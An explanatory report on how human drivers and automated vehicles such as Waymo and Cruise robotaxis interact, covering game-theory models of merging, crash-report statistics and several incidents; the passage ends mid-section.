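# Human Drivers and Automated Vehicles: Unpredictable Interaction and the Outcomes of Repeated Encounters

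## Human drivers and automated vehicles on the same road

An automated vehicle is a vehicle whose software does all the driving in the conditions its makers built it for. Many writers also call it an "autonomous vehicle" or "AV". Automated vehicles have carried paying passengers on public roads for several years, among drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who react to them, get used to them and sometimes take advantage of them. Traffic engineers call it mixed traffic when human-driven and automated vehicles share a road. How well mixed traffic works depends on how everyone's actions combine, so a street can jam even when every car on it is being driven sensibly.

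### Driver assistance and automated driving

The word "self-driving" covers very different products. The usual way to classify them is a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both at once, while the human watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the software drives by itself in certain conditions, such as slow freeway traffic, but the human has to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human within its limits, which may be the streets of one city, and a Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) divides the scale into three groups: no automation at Level 0, assisted driving at Levels 1 and 2, and automated driving from Level 3 up.

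Driver assistance is software that brakes or steers while a human remains responsible for driving. A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no driver inside, which makes it a Level 4 automated vehicle. Level 3 cars are harder to classify because they switch between automated and ordinary driving. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) includes them in its survey only while the automated mode is running.

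The distinction also matters to other people on the road. The driver of a Level 2 car can still decide whether to let another driver into the lane, and the car usually looks like any other from the outside. A robotaxi with sensors on its roof is easy to recognize, so other drivers can form expectations about robotaxis in particular.

### The size of the fleets

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. By May, a spokesperson put the number above 500,000, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gave the same national figure in December, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024.

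Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports the most recent count, which comes from a regulator and covers only California. There were 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, about 50 percent more than a year earlier. Mileage matters more than rides to other drivers, because an empty robotaxi takes up as much road as a full one. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September, 47.9 percent of them without a rider.

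Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The cars are concentrated in certain cities, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles by Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger (2026) cites in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, was present in 30 cities by October, some of them only for testing, and drove about 34 million kilometers in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

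In November 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market that had them, after California's motor vehicle department barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Сега, *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, 2026). For now, most encounters between people and robotaxis happen on city streets.

### A merge, step by step

A freeway merge is still the easiest place to see what drivers have to work out about each other. For example, suppose a car on an on-ramp is doing 25 meters per second (about 56 mph) with 200 meters of ramp left. A second car, on the main road, is 40 meters behind it and doing 30 meters per second (67 mph). The first car will reach the end of the ramp in eight seconds, which is also how long the second car needs to close the 40-meter gap. If neither driver changes speed or lane, they will be side by side when the ramp ends.

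The merging driver checks the mirror to judge the distance to the car behind and how fast it is shrinking, then signals, accelerates and drifts toward the line. The turn signal is a formal request, but the driver on the main road learns more from the merging car's speed and position. A driver who is gaining speed close to the line probably means to go first.

The driver on the main road now has to choose whether to let the other car in. If they slow to match the merging car's speed, the gap stops shrinking, and the merging driver takes that as permission. If they hold their speed or close up on the car in front, the merging driver takes that as a refusal, lifts off the accelerator, lets them pass and drops in behind. The drivers settle this in a few seconds without speaking.

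Any of these inferences can be wrong. The driver on the main road may have slowed because of brake lights ahead, not to let anyone in. Such guesses mostly work because people drive in similar ways for similar reasons. A driver can guess why another car is slowing by considering what would make them slow down in the same place.

That question is less useful with an automated vehicle. The vehicle may slow because its software gives some small probability to a pedestrian stepping out, or because its engineers chose a longer following distance than local drivers keep. In both cases, a driver on the ramp sees a gap opening and may read it as an invitation, with no human driver's face or wave to confirm it. Lorente and colleagues observe that road users rely on explicit rules, such as turn signals, and on implicit ones, such as body language. An automated vehicle can signal, but it has little besides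 its own movement to replace body language. They add that designers have defaulted to risk-averse vehicles because they cannot capture the full complexity of human settings. Such vehicles can therefore be expected to slow for no visible reason.

Automated vehicles also have difficulty predicting what people will do. Rahmani and colleagues point out that an automated vehicle has no access to other people's intentions or planned maneuvers. Its software has to infer them from motion, context and the traffic rules, and this information is always partial.

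### Policies and repeated encounters

A policy is the rule by which a driver or a program turns observations into actions. In symbols, it is a function π that assigns each state *s* (speeds, gaps, positions, signals) an action *a* = π(*s*), such as braking at a certain rate. Human drivers have policies, though they could not write them down. Engineers can program a policy by hand or train it from recordings. In the simplest training method that Rahmani and colleagues describe, engineers collect many examples, each pairing a situation with what an expert driver did in it. They then adjust the program until its actions differ as little as possible, on average, from the recorded ones.

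Adaptation is a change in one party's policy that comes from experience of the other's behavior. A driver who has met twenty robotaxis and now leaves less room when cutting in front of them has adapted. A policy can respond to other cars without changing, as when a driver brakes whenever the car in front brakes.

In mixed traffic, each person adapts from their own experience, while a robotaxi generally drives the same way from day to day until the company installs new software. Every car that receives the update then changes in the same way.

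In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a repeated game is a situation in which people face the same choice again and again, so that past behavior can affect later choices. Two strangers on a ramp are hardly in a repeated game, because they will probably never meet again. But a commuter in San Francisco, which has more than a thousand Waymo cars, may seldom see the same car twice and still encounter the same driving policy every day. Whatever the commuter learns from one Waymo car is likely to hold for the next, which isn't true of human drivers because they vary too much.

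An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. An emergent outcome is a result for the whole traffic system that no participant chose and that tests of a single vehicle do not show.

### The game of chicken

The game of chicken is the standard model for two drivers who both want to go first. Two cars approach each other on a road with room for one, and each driver either goes straight or swerves. If you go straight and the other driver swerves, you get 10. Swerving lowers your payoff by 4, to 6. If you both go straight, you collide and each get 0. In the table, your payoff comes first and the other driver's second.

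| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| You go straight | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the two meet only once, a driver who expects the other to swerve does better by going straight (10 rather than 6), and a driver who expects the other to go straight does better by swerving (6 rather than 0). So there are two equilibria, and in each of them one driver goes straight while the other swerves. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, since either could gain 4 by going straight. The payoffs are symmetrical, so they give no basis for choosing between the equilibria, and the drivers will crash if each acts on the one they prefer.

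There is another equilibrium if drivers may choose at random. When the other driver swerves six times in ten, going straight has an average payoff of 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as swerving, so a driver gains nothing by switching. If both drivers behave this way, they collide in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of encounters. A real crash is far worse than missing out on a payoff of 6. Setting its payoff at minus 1,000 lowers the collision rate to about one in 64,000 encounters, because drivers go straight less often. It does not change the two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, so it does not determine who goes first.

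Traffic law often settles which driver should yield. A yield sign in effect selects one of the two equilibria and makes the choice known to both drivers. Problems arise where no rule covers the situation, or where everyone knows that people ignore the rule.

If the same two drivers meet every day and both always swerve, each gets 6 a day. If they instead alternate in giving way, a pattern called turn-taking, each gets 10 one day and 6 the next, an average of 8. Turn-taking is also stable, because a driver who goes straight out of turn gets 0 instead of 6, and one who swerves out of turn gets 6 instead of 10.

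Instead of taking turns, one driver may always go while the other always gives way. Neither can then gain by changing alone, and the payoffs stay at 10 and 6 indefinitely. The total is 16 per encounter under either arrangement, but it is divided differently. A driver who keeps meeting cars that reliably yield has no selfish reason to start taking turns. Driver assistance can also change the payoffs, as in one experiment with a repeated version of the game.

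### Four ways to an unintended result

Interaction on the road leads to results nobody intended in four main ways: people adapt, small disturbances grow, several equilibria exist, and copies of one program act alike. All four fit into a broader scheme in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which covers systems where many AI agents interact with one another and with people.

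Their scheme has three failure modes. Miscoordination is failure among parties with the same goal, conflict is failure to cooperate among parties whose goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want. They class a failure between two automated vehicles on the same road as miscoordination, because a collision would harm each far more than a risky overtaking maneuver could benefit it. Chicken is closer to conflict, which they define broadly enough to cover any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for the other. A crash fits this definition, and so does the outcome when both drivers swerve, since one of them could have had 10 while the other still got 6.

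Seven mechanisms, called risk factors, produce these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilizing dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only a group has), and security weaknesses. The merge is an example of information asymmetry because each driver knows something about their own intentions that the other has to guess.

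People's adaptation to automated vehicles falls mainly under destabilizing dynamics. Hammond and colleagues distinguish systems in which only actions change from systems in which policies also change, and the latter are much harder to forecast. Engineers may tune a car's software on drivers who have never encountered a robotaxi. A year later, the same drivers know that the car brakes for anyone who edges in, so the software has to handle driving behavior that its engineers never observed.

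Small disturbances can grow and destabilize traffic even if every driver follows a fixed policy and learns nothing. Suppose each driver in a line of cars reacts a little late and so slows 10 percent more than the car in front did. A 2 km/h drop in speed at the head of the line becomes a drop of more than 13 km/h twenty cars back, because 1.1 to the twentieth power is about 6.7.

When several equilibria exist, competent parties can still fail by settling on different ones. Driving on the left or on the right is safe as long as everyone chooses the same side. Hammond and colleagues use this example to illustrate miscoordination and build it into a test with language models. Differences in local customs create a milder form of the problem. In Pittsburgh, drivers often let the first left-turning car go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green, but the same turn risks a crash in places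 without that custom.

Copies of the same program behave alike, which Hammond and colleagues classify under network effects, as homogeneity and correlated failure. A person's odd habit affects one car, but odd behavior in a robotaxi's software appears wherever the software runs, possibly in many cars at once. In Atlanta, for example, more than a dozen empty Waymo cars drove into the same dead-end street and out again. A fleet can do harm even when engineers examine each car alone and find it working as intended.

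The scheme is useful only as a vocabulary. Hammond and colleagues were writing mainly about advanced AI agents, and they say that the risk factors overlap. A list of mechanisms also doesn't show how often each one operates on a real road.

### Hard to predict and merely rare

People who write about automated vehicles often confuse rare events with events that are hard to predict. The frequency of a rare event may be known very well. Twenty heads in a row is rare, but we can calculate that it happens once in 1,048,576 tries. Events that are hard to predict may also be common. Traffic waves can form on a crowded freeway every weekday afternoon, yet nobody can say which tap on a brake pedal will start the next one.

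An outcome can be hard to predict for several reasons. In a chaotic system, as Hammond and colleagues explain, small differences in the starting point lead to quite different results. In the game of Chicken, an observer can know every payoff exactly and still be unable to say who will swerve, because the payoffs are consistent with more than one outcome. When people adapt, prediction is difficult because the behavior being predicted keeps changing.

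Rare faults usually appear if automated vehicles drive enough miles. A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles on average should appear about three times in the 33.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California in one quarter, and the chance that it would not appear at all is about 4 percent. That calculation assumes a constant rate, which is reasonable for a defective sensor but much less so for the number of drivers who cut in front of a robotaxi. Earlier miles show how people treated the cars before learning how the cars would react, and more of those miles would not have shown how people behave afterward.

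## Other drivers hitting robotaxis: the crash reports of 2025 and 2026

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. NHTSA introduced this rule, the Standing General Order, in 2021, mainly to find defects. Each report has coded fields, such as speed and injuries, and a short narrative that the company writes. In most of the serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, another driver ran into the Waymo. It is much harder to tell from the reports whether the Waymo's own driving contributed to the crash.

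### Seventy-eight serious crashes

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviews the crash reports that Waymo filed between August 15, 2025 and March 16, 2026. It focuses on the 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo's vehicles probably drove more than 100 million miles over the period covered.

In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these, moving in 13, yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle in six, and stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger in four. In the remaining crash, a car ran at high speed into a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo.

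In 12 more crashes, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction. In one that looks deliberate, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo, backed into it when it stopped, then pulled forward and backed into it again. In another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo, for example by turning left across its path or crossing over from the oncoming lane. In two others, nothing touched the Waymo. In one of those, on US 101 in San Francisco, two other vehicles collided beside a Waymo that had stopped on the freeway.

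Understanding AI considered the fault mixed or unclear in the remaining four crashes. A Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving. Another hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6. A third stopped in a crosswalk in Palo Alto, where a cyclist crossing against a red light ran into its side. In the fourth crash, in Phoenix, a car hit a Waymo from behind, bringing the total number of rear-end crashes into a Waymo to 49.

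The 24 crashes at signs and lights are the easiest to explain. Cars routinely stop there, so the driver behind had good reason to expect it, and the Waymo could probably have done little to prevent the crash. The same goes for the line of stopped cars. In the other 24, counting Phoenix, the Waymo was moving, yielding or stopping for a passenger, so how and where it slowed down may have mattered. It may also have made no difference, because a driver looking at a phone can run into a car travelling at a steady speed.

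Understanding AI singles out two crashes in which the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there (phantom braking). In one, the company attributed the stop to the "detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In the other, the Waymo started to move, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, and the company did not say why.

### Phoenix and Denver

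The Phoenix crash happened early one afternoon in December 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces what Waymo told NHTSA. The Waymo was in the second lane from the right when a dog came into the road from the curb. The Waymo began to slow and move into the rightmost lane, and while it was slowing, a car hit it from behind. The report lists the Waymo's speed as 9 mph. The Waymo's passenger went to the hospital with minor injuries.

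Understanding AI thought it possible that the Waymo had braked suddenly and surprised the other driver. The report isn't detailed enough to confirm this, because Waymo did not state how fast its car was going before the dog appeared, how hard it braked, or how far back the other car was. If the Waymo slowed from 35 mph to 9 in two seconds, a driver close behind would have had little chance of avoiding the crash. If it took six seconds, the other driver probably wasn't watching the road. The phrase "began slowing" could describe either case. A human driver might also have braked hard for a dog, in which case automation had little to do with the crash.

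On August 27, 2026, an empty Waymo driving slowly along West 8th Avenue in Denver stopped as it approached Delaware Street, where there is no stop sign, traffic light or marked crosswalk. A van behind it also stopped, but seconds later a third vehicle hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo, according to CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*. The van driver said there was no traffic ahead and nobody crossing, but Waymo said its car had slowed steadily and stopped for a pedestrian who was waiting at the curb and then crossed. Police cited the third driver for following too closely, as Metzger (2026) reports in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

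Both accounts could be true. The Waymo's sensors may detect a person on the curb whom the driver behind never notices, and many drivers would not stop for someone just standing there. Like the driver on the on-ramp, the van driver had to guess why the car ahead was slowing. He saw no reason, but he stopped in time, so the Waymo probably did not brake too hard for the driver directly behind it to react. The third driver told CBS Colorado, "I look up, and my airbags are going off." That sounds more like inattention than surprise at a sudden stop. Still, the van would not have been stopped in the lane if the Waymo had kept going.

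### Fault and cause

Police cite a driver for breaking a rule, but a crash usually has several necessary causes, and engineers who want to prevent the next one need to know them all.

Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 mph, 15 meters apart. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 6 meters per second squared. If the front car slows gently, at 2 meters per second squared, the gap shrinks by less than 4 meters before the second car slows to the same speed. If the front car brakes hard, at 7 meters per second squared, it stops in about 13 meters. The car behind needs 35 meters to stop but has only 28, the original gap plus the front car's stopping distance, so it hits the stationary car at about 21 mph. The second driver would normally get the blame for the crash, but was following at the same distance both times, and only the front car's braking made the difference.

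Insurance claims have the same limitation as police citations. Waymo points to a study of more than 25 million miles in which its cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. This is strong evidence that Waymo is seldom liable, but it doesn't measure how often a Waymo's braking contributed to a crash that another driver's insurer paid for.

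### A high share is not a high rate

Collisions from behind made up 62 percent of the 78 crashes. That share could be high because people rear-end Waymos unusually often or because other types of crash are rarer.

Waymo's latest safety figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, show this happening. The table compares the number of Waymo crashes with a reported injury to the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The "front-to-rear" category includes both crashes in which the Waymo hit another car and crashes in which another car hit the Waymo.

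| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

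With the smaller categories added, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 180. Front-to-rear crashes make up roughly 17 percent of the human total and 48 percent of Waymo's. Waymo's share is higher, even though it had little more than half as many front-to-rear crashes, because it had so few crashes of the kinds that are most common among human drivers.

Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it used a peer-reviewed method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* and also found that the largest reduction was in intersection crashes. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes and a 55 percent lower rate of police-reported crashes, as Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

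Waymo adjusts the human crash numbers in several ways. It starts from police records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury count, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the expected number of front-to-rear injury crashes would drop from 169 to about 115, and Waymo's 88 would be only 23 percent lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag. It had 34 front-to-rear crashes of that kind against 57 expected, or 41 percent fewer, so the correction alone does not explain its advantage.

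The best outside check is a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher, but it was based on only two crashes.

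Teoh and colleagues also distinguished the striking car from the car in front, which Waymo's table does not do. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymos ran into the car ahead twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, or 0.26 times per million miles, against 0.43 for human-driven cars. The Waymo rate is 40 percent lower, but with so few crashes the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. People probably hit Waymos from behind less often than they hit each other, though the data don't quite rule out equal rates.

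The large difference between the two reductions is not surprising, because an automated vehicle has nearly full control over whether it hits the car in front and much less over whether the driver behind is paying attention.

The IIHS and Waymo figures both show about four-fifths fewer injury crashes for Waymo, but they use very different human crash rates. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77. For San Francisco, the rates are 1.27 and 6.71. Teoh and colleagues covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, and used police-reported crashes without correction. They also excluded Waymo injury crashes too minor for anyone to report, which is why the percentage reductions are still similar.

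Early test cars did worse. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, found that conventional cars hit automated ones from behind twice as often as they hit each other. Differences in reporting probably explain part of this, because California required companies to report any damage, however small, and ordinary drivers leave many minor collisions unreported.

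### Human error or unexpected braking

Human error may explain nearly all of these collisions. On this reading, drivers follow too closely or look away, and they would have hit any car in front of them. The 24 crashes at signs and lights fit this explanation well. So do the judgments of Teoh and colleagues, who reviewed 64 driverless Waymo crashes and considered the Waymo the main contributor in five and possibly the main contributor in five more.

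Jang's results are consistent with this. Using crash reports from all the companies between 2021 and 2024, Jang divided the number of times an automated vehicle rear-ended another vehicle by the number of times one was rear-ended. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. For driverless vehicles it was 0.12, which means they rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended.

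The alternative reading is that automated vehicles contribute to some of the crashes by slowing down when the drivers behind don't expect it. In another report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces, a Waymo moved off when a red light turned green, then stopped for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The car waiting behind then hit it. The Waymo was right to stop, but a driver who sees a green light and the car ahead pulling away will tend to follow.

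The idea is old. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of twelve early accidents, blamed the automated car for only one, but traced most of the others to a driver who had expected the automated car to behave differently. Teoh and colleagues also provide some support. In the 53 front-to-rear crashes in their sample that were serious enough to report, the automated vehicle struck the other car in only three, but they judged it to be the main or possible main contributor in seven. In at least four crashes, therefore, they thought the automated vehicle might be chiefly responsible even though it was the one hit. Their sample includes cars from other companies and cars with a safety driver.

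There is also evidence that robotaxis brake hard, whether or not it leads to crashes. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarizes a TechCrunch investigation into injuries among test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that did not exist. These cars were being tested, so passengers may have a smoother ride.

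Human error and unexpected braking can both contribute to the same crash, and the low overall rates don't show how many crashes would not have happened without the braking. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymo crashes took place on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymos could therefore be in fewer rear-end crashes because they use slower streets, and still be in more of them than a smoother driver would be on those streets.

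Jang also considers whether abrupt braking leads more people to hit automated vehicles from behind. If it did, the ratio of 0.12 would make the vehicles look better than they are. Jang found no sign of this, because automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact. But this is a weak test of braking, since a car hit halfway through a hard stop is still moving, as the Waymo in Phoenix was.

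### What the crash reports omit

Waymo did not state the braking force or the distance to the car behind, the two most important numbers here, in either the Phoenix report or the one about the green light. Companies also write the narratives, and their wording affects how a crash is interpreted. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other in each report. In 26 crashes, the coded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other, but the model's classification, based on the narrative, matched in only seven of them.

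Some narratives lack basic facts that the company entered elsewhere in the same report. Jang found that the narratives omitted the injury in 18 of 241 injury crashes, and omitted the police in 237 of 512 crashes where the form named a police agency. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts almost everything important.

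Companies do not have to report mileage either. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates. Comparisons over time are also difficult because NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage in June 2025.

Waymo includes a crash in its rate comparison only if something touched the Waymo, because police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit. The rule applies equally to Waymos and human drivers, but it excludes crashes that a stopped robotaxi contributes to without being hit, such as the US 101 crash. The Denver crash would also have been excluded if the van had stopped a little farther back.

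### A comparison that could settle it

Crashes at red lights could serve as a control. Every driver expects the car in front to stop at a red light, so the rate at which people run into Waymos there mostly reflects their own inattention and the kind of streets Waymo uses. If people hit Waymos 40 percent less often than other cars, both at red lights and when the car in front slows somewhere else, there would be no difference for unusual braking to explain. If the advantage shrank or disappeared away from red lights, unusual braking would be the likely reason.

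Jang's figures allow a crude version of this test. Among vehicles struck from behind, 52 percent of automated vehicles and 65 percent of human-driven vehicles were stationary at impact. For every 100 crashes into a stationary vehicle, there were therefore about 92 into a moving one among automated vehicles and about 55 among human-driven vehicles. Unexpected braking could explain this difference, but so could other factors. The moving vehicles include those traveling at a steady speed, some stationary vehicles may have just braked hard, and Jang gives no margin of error for the percentages.

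A proper test would need the speed of both cars and the gap between them for roughly the last ten seconds before each crash, and the reason the front car slowed down. Researchers could then compare Waymos with human-driven cars that braked on the same streets, for similar reasons, with another vehicle equally close behind. They would also need data on the many times a car braked and nobody hit it, since crashes alone can't show how risky a given kind of braking is. Waymo's sensors already record much of this. To collect it for human-driven cars, researchers would have to fit a large number of them with cameras and distance sensors.

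## Stopping in the wrong place and moving at the wrong time: four incidents

Close study of individual incidents can show how a particular stop led to an injury, which crash rates can't. It requires separating what a person did, how the vehicle responded and what harm followed. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi drove off when it should have stayed still. On US 101, in Scottsdale and in Miami, robotaxis stayed where they were for too long.

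### San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars pulled away, and a pedestrian started across the far crosswalk against the signal. She got past the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her back into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

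Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned: a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of the company's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their timelines. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
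| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car, which is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers a second stop |
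| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet farther on |

Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. First, the software recorded a frontal impact as a side impact. It inferred where the car had been hit from the pedestrian's last tracked position, but the car's body hid all but a raised leg from the laser sensors. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. Second, the car's map mislabeled the edge of that lane. The car was already in the lane, but the software rejected its position and moved the car to find a better one.

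The Nissan driver caused the first injury. It is less clear whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points to a calculation in the same analysis, which found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the collision. The margin was small, because a car traveling at 18.4 mph must brake at 5.2 meters per second squared to stop within 21.5 feet. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, it must brake at 8.3 meters per second squared, which is close to the limit for ordinary tires on a dry road.

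There is no such disagreement about the dragging. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and found out what had happened before driving on. Cruise's remote staff could have helped with that, but the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second.

### What became of Cruise

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise employees tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24.

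In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It told NHTSA that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A year later, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operating.

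Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators and, as law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes, its clients include both Cruise and GM.

### US 101, October 2025

By October 2025, Waymo was testing on freeways but had not yet qualified all its cars for them. On a rainy Saturday morning, a routing error sent one of the unqualified cars onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, as Understanding AI reports. A passenger was on board, according to Waymo's account, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces. The car halted at the stop sign at the end of the ramp, drove about 30 meters along the right lane and stopped again at a spot with no shoulder.

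Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, two buses and two cars came off the ramp and passed the Waymo on the left. Then an SUV moved into the left lane to get around the Waymo, and the SUV's front corner touched the side of a pickup already there. The pickup lost control, broke through the barrier and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain but declined to go to the hospital.

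The SUV driver moved into a lane that was not clear. The Waymo never touched either vehicle, but it had made the merge much harder. A driver who accelerates briskly from the stop sign, at 2 meters per second squared, reaches only about 25 mph after 30 meters. With the right lane blocked, anyone leaving the ramp had to move left into moving traffic at about that speed or less, in the rain. Four drivers managed it, but that hardly shows the merge was safe.

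After the crash, the passenger got out and the Waymo drove on down the freeway by itself, so it had not broken down, at least not permanently. Waymo also reported that the car was within the conditions its software was built for. That may mean the software could handle freeways but this car was not permitted to use them. Either way, stopping there was probably more dangerous than continuing to the next exit.

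### Scottsdale and Miami

Just after midnight one day in November 2025, two passengers in the back of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, took off their seat belts and opened the right rear door. The car had been going 35 mph, according to Waymo. Its software detected the open door and began to slow the car in its lane. One of the passengers, a teenager, stepped out before the car had stopped, and the right rear tire came to rest on his foot.

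The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. He went to the hospital, but the foot was not broken. Waymo's report, also on Platform Aeronaut, classes his injuries as moderate. The passenger chose to leave a moving car, and braking for the open door was sensible. The mistake was staying on his foot afterward, though rolling off was not obviously safe either. The right direction depended on how he was lying, which is hard to judge from sensors mounted above the wheels. Someone had to find out quickly, by talking to the passengers or sending help.

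In Miami in March 2026, a Waymo took the MacArthur Causeway because construction had closed Biscayne Boulevard, and it reached the edge of its service area on a highway ramp. Nobody on the road had done anything unusual. *Self-Driving Waymo Traps Rider on Miami's MacArthur Causeway*, a Miami New Times article based on the passenger's Reddit post, reports that the car braked hard and stopped diagonally across the ramp. When the passenger demanded that it move, it went a little way up the ramp and braked again at the boundary.

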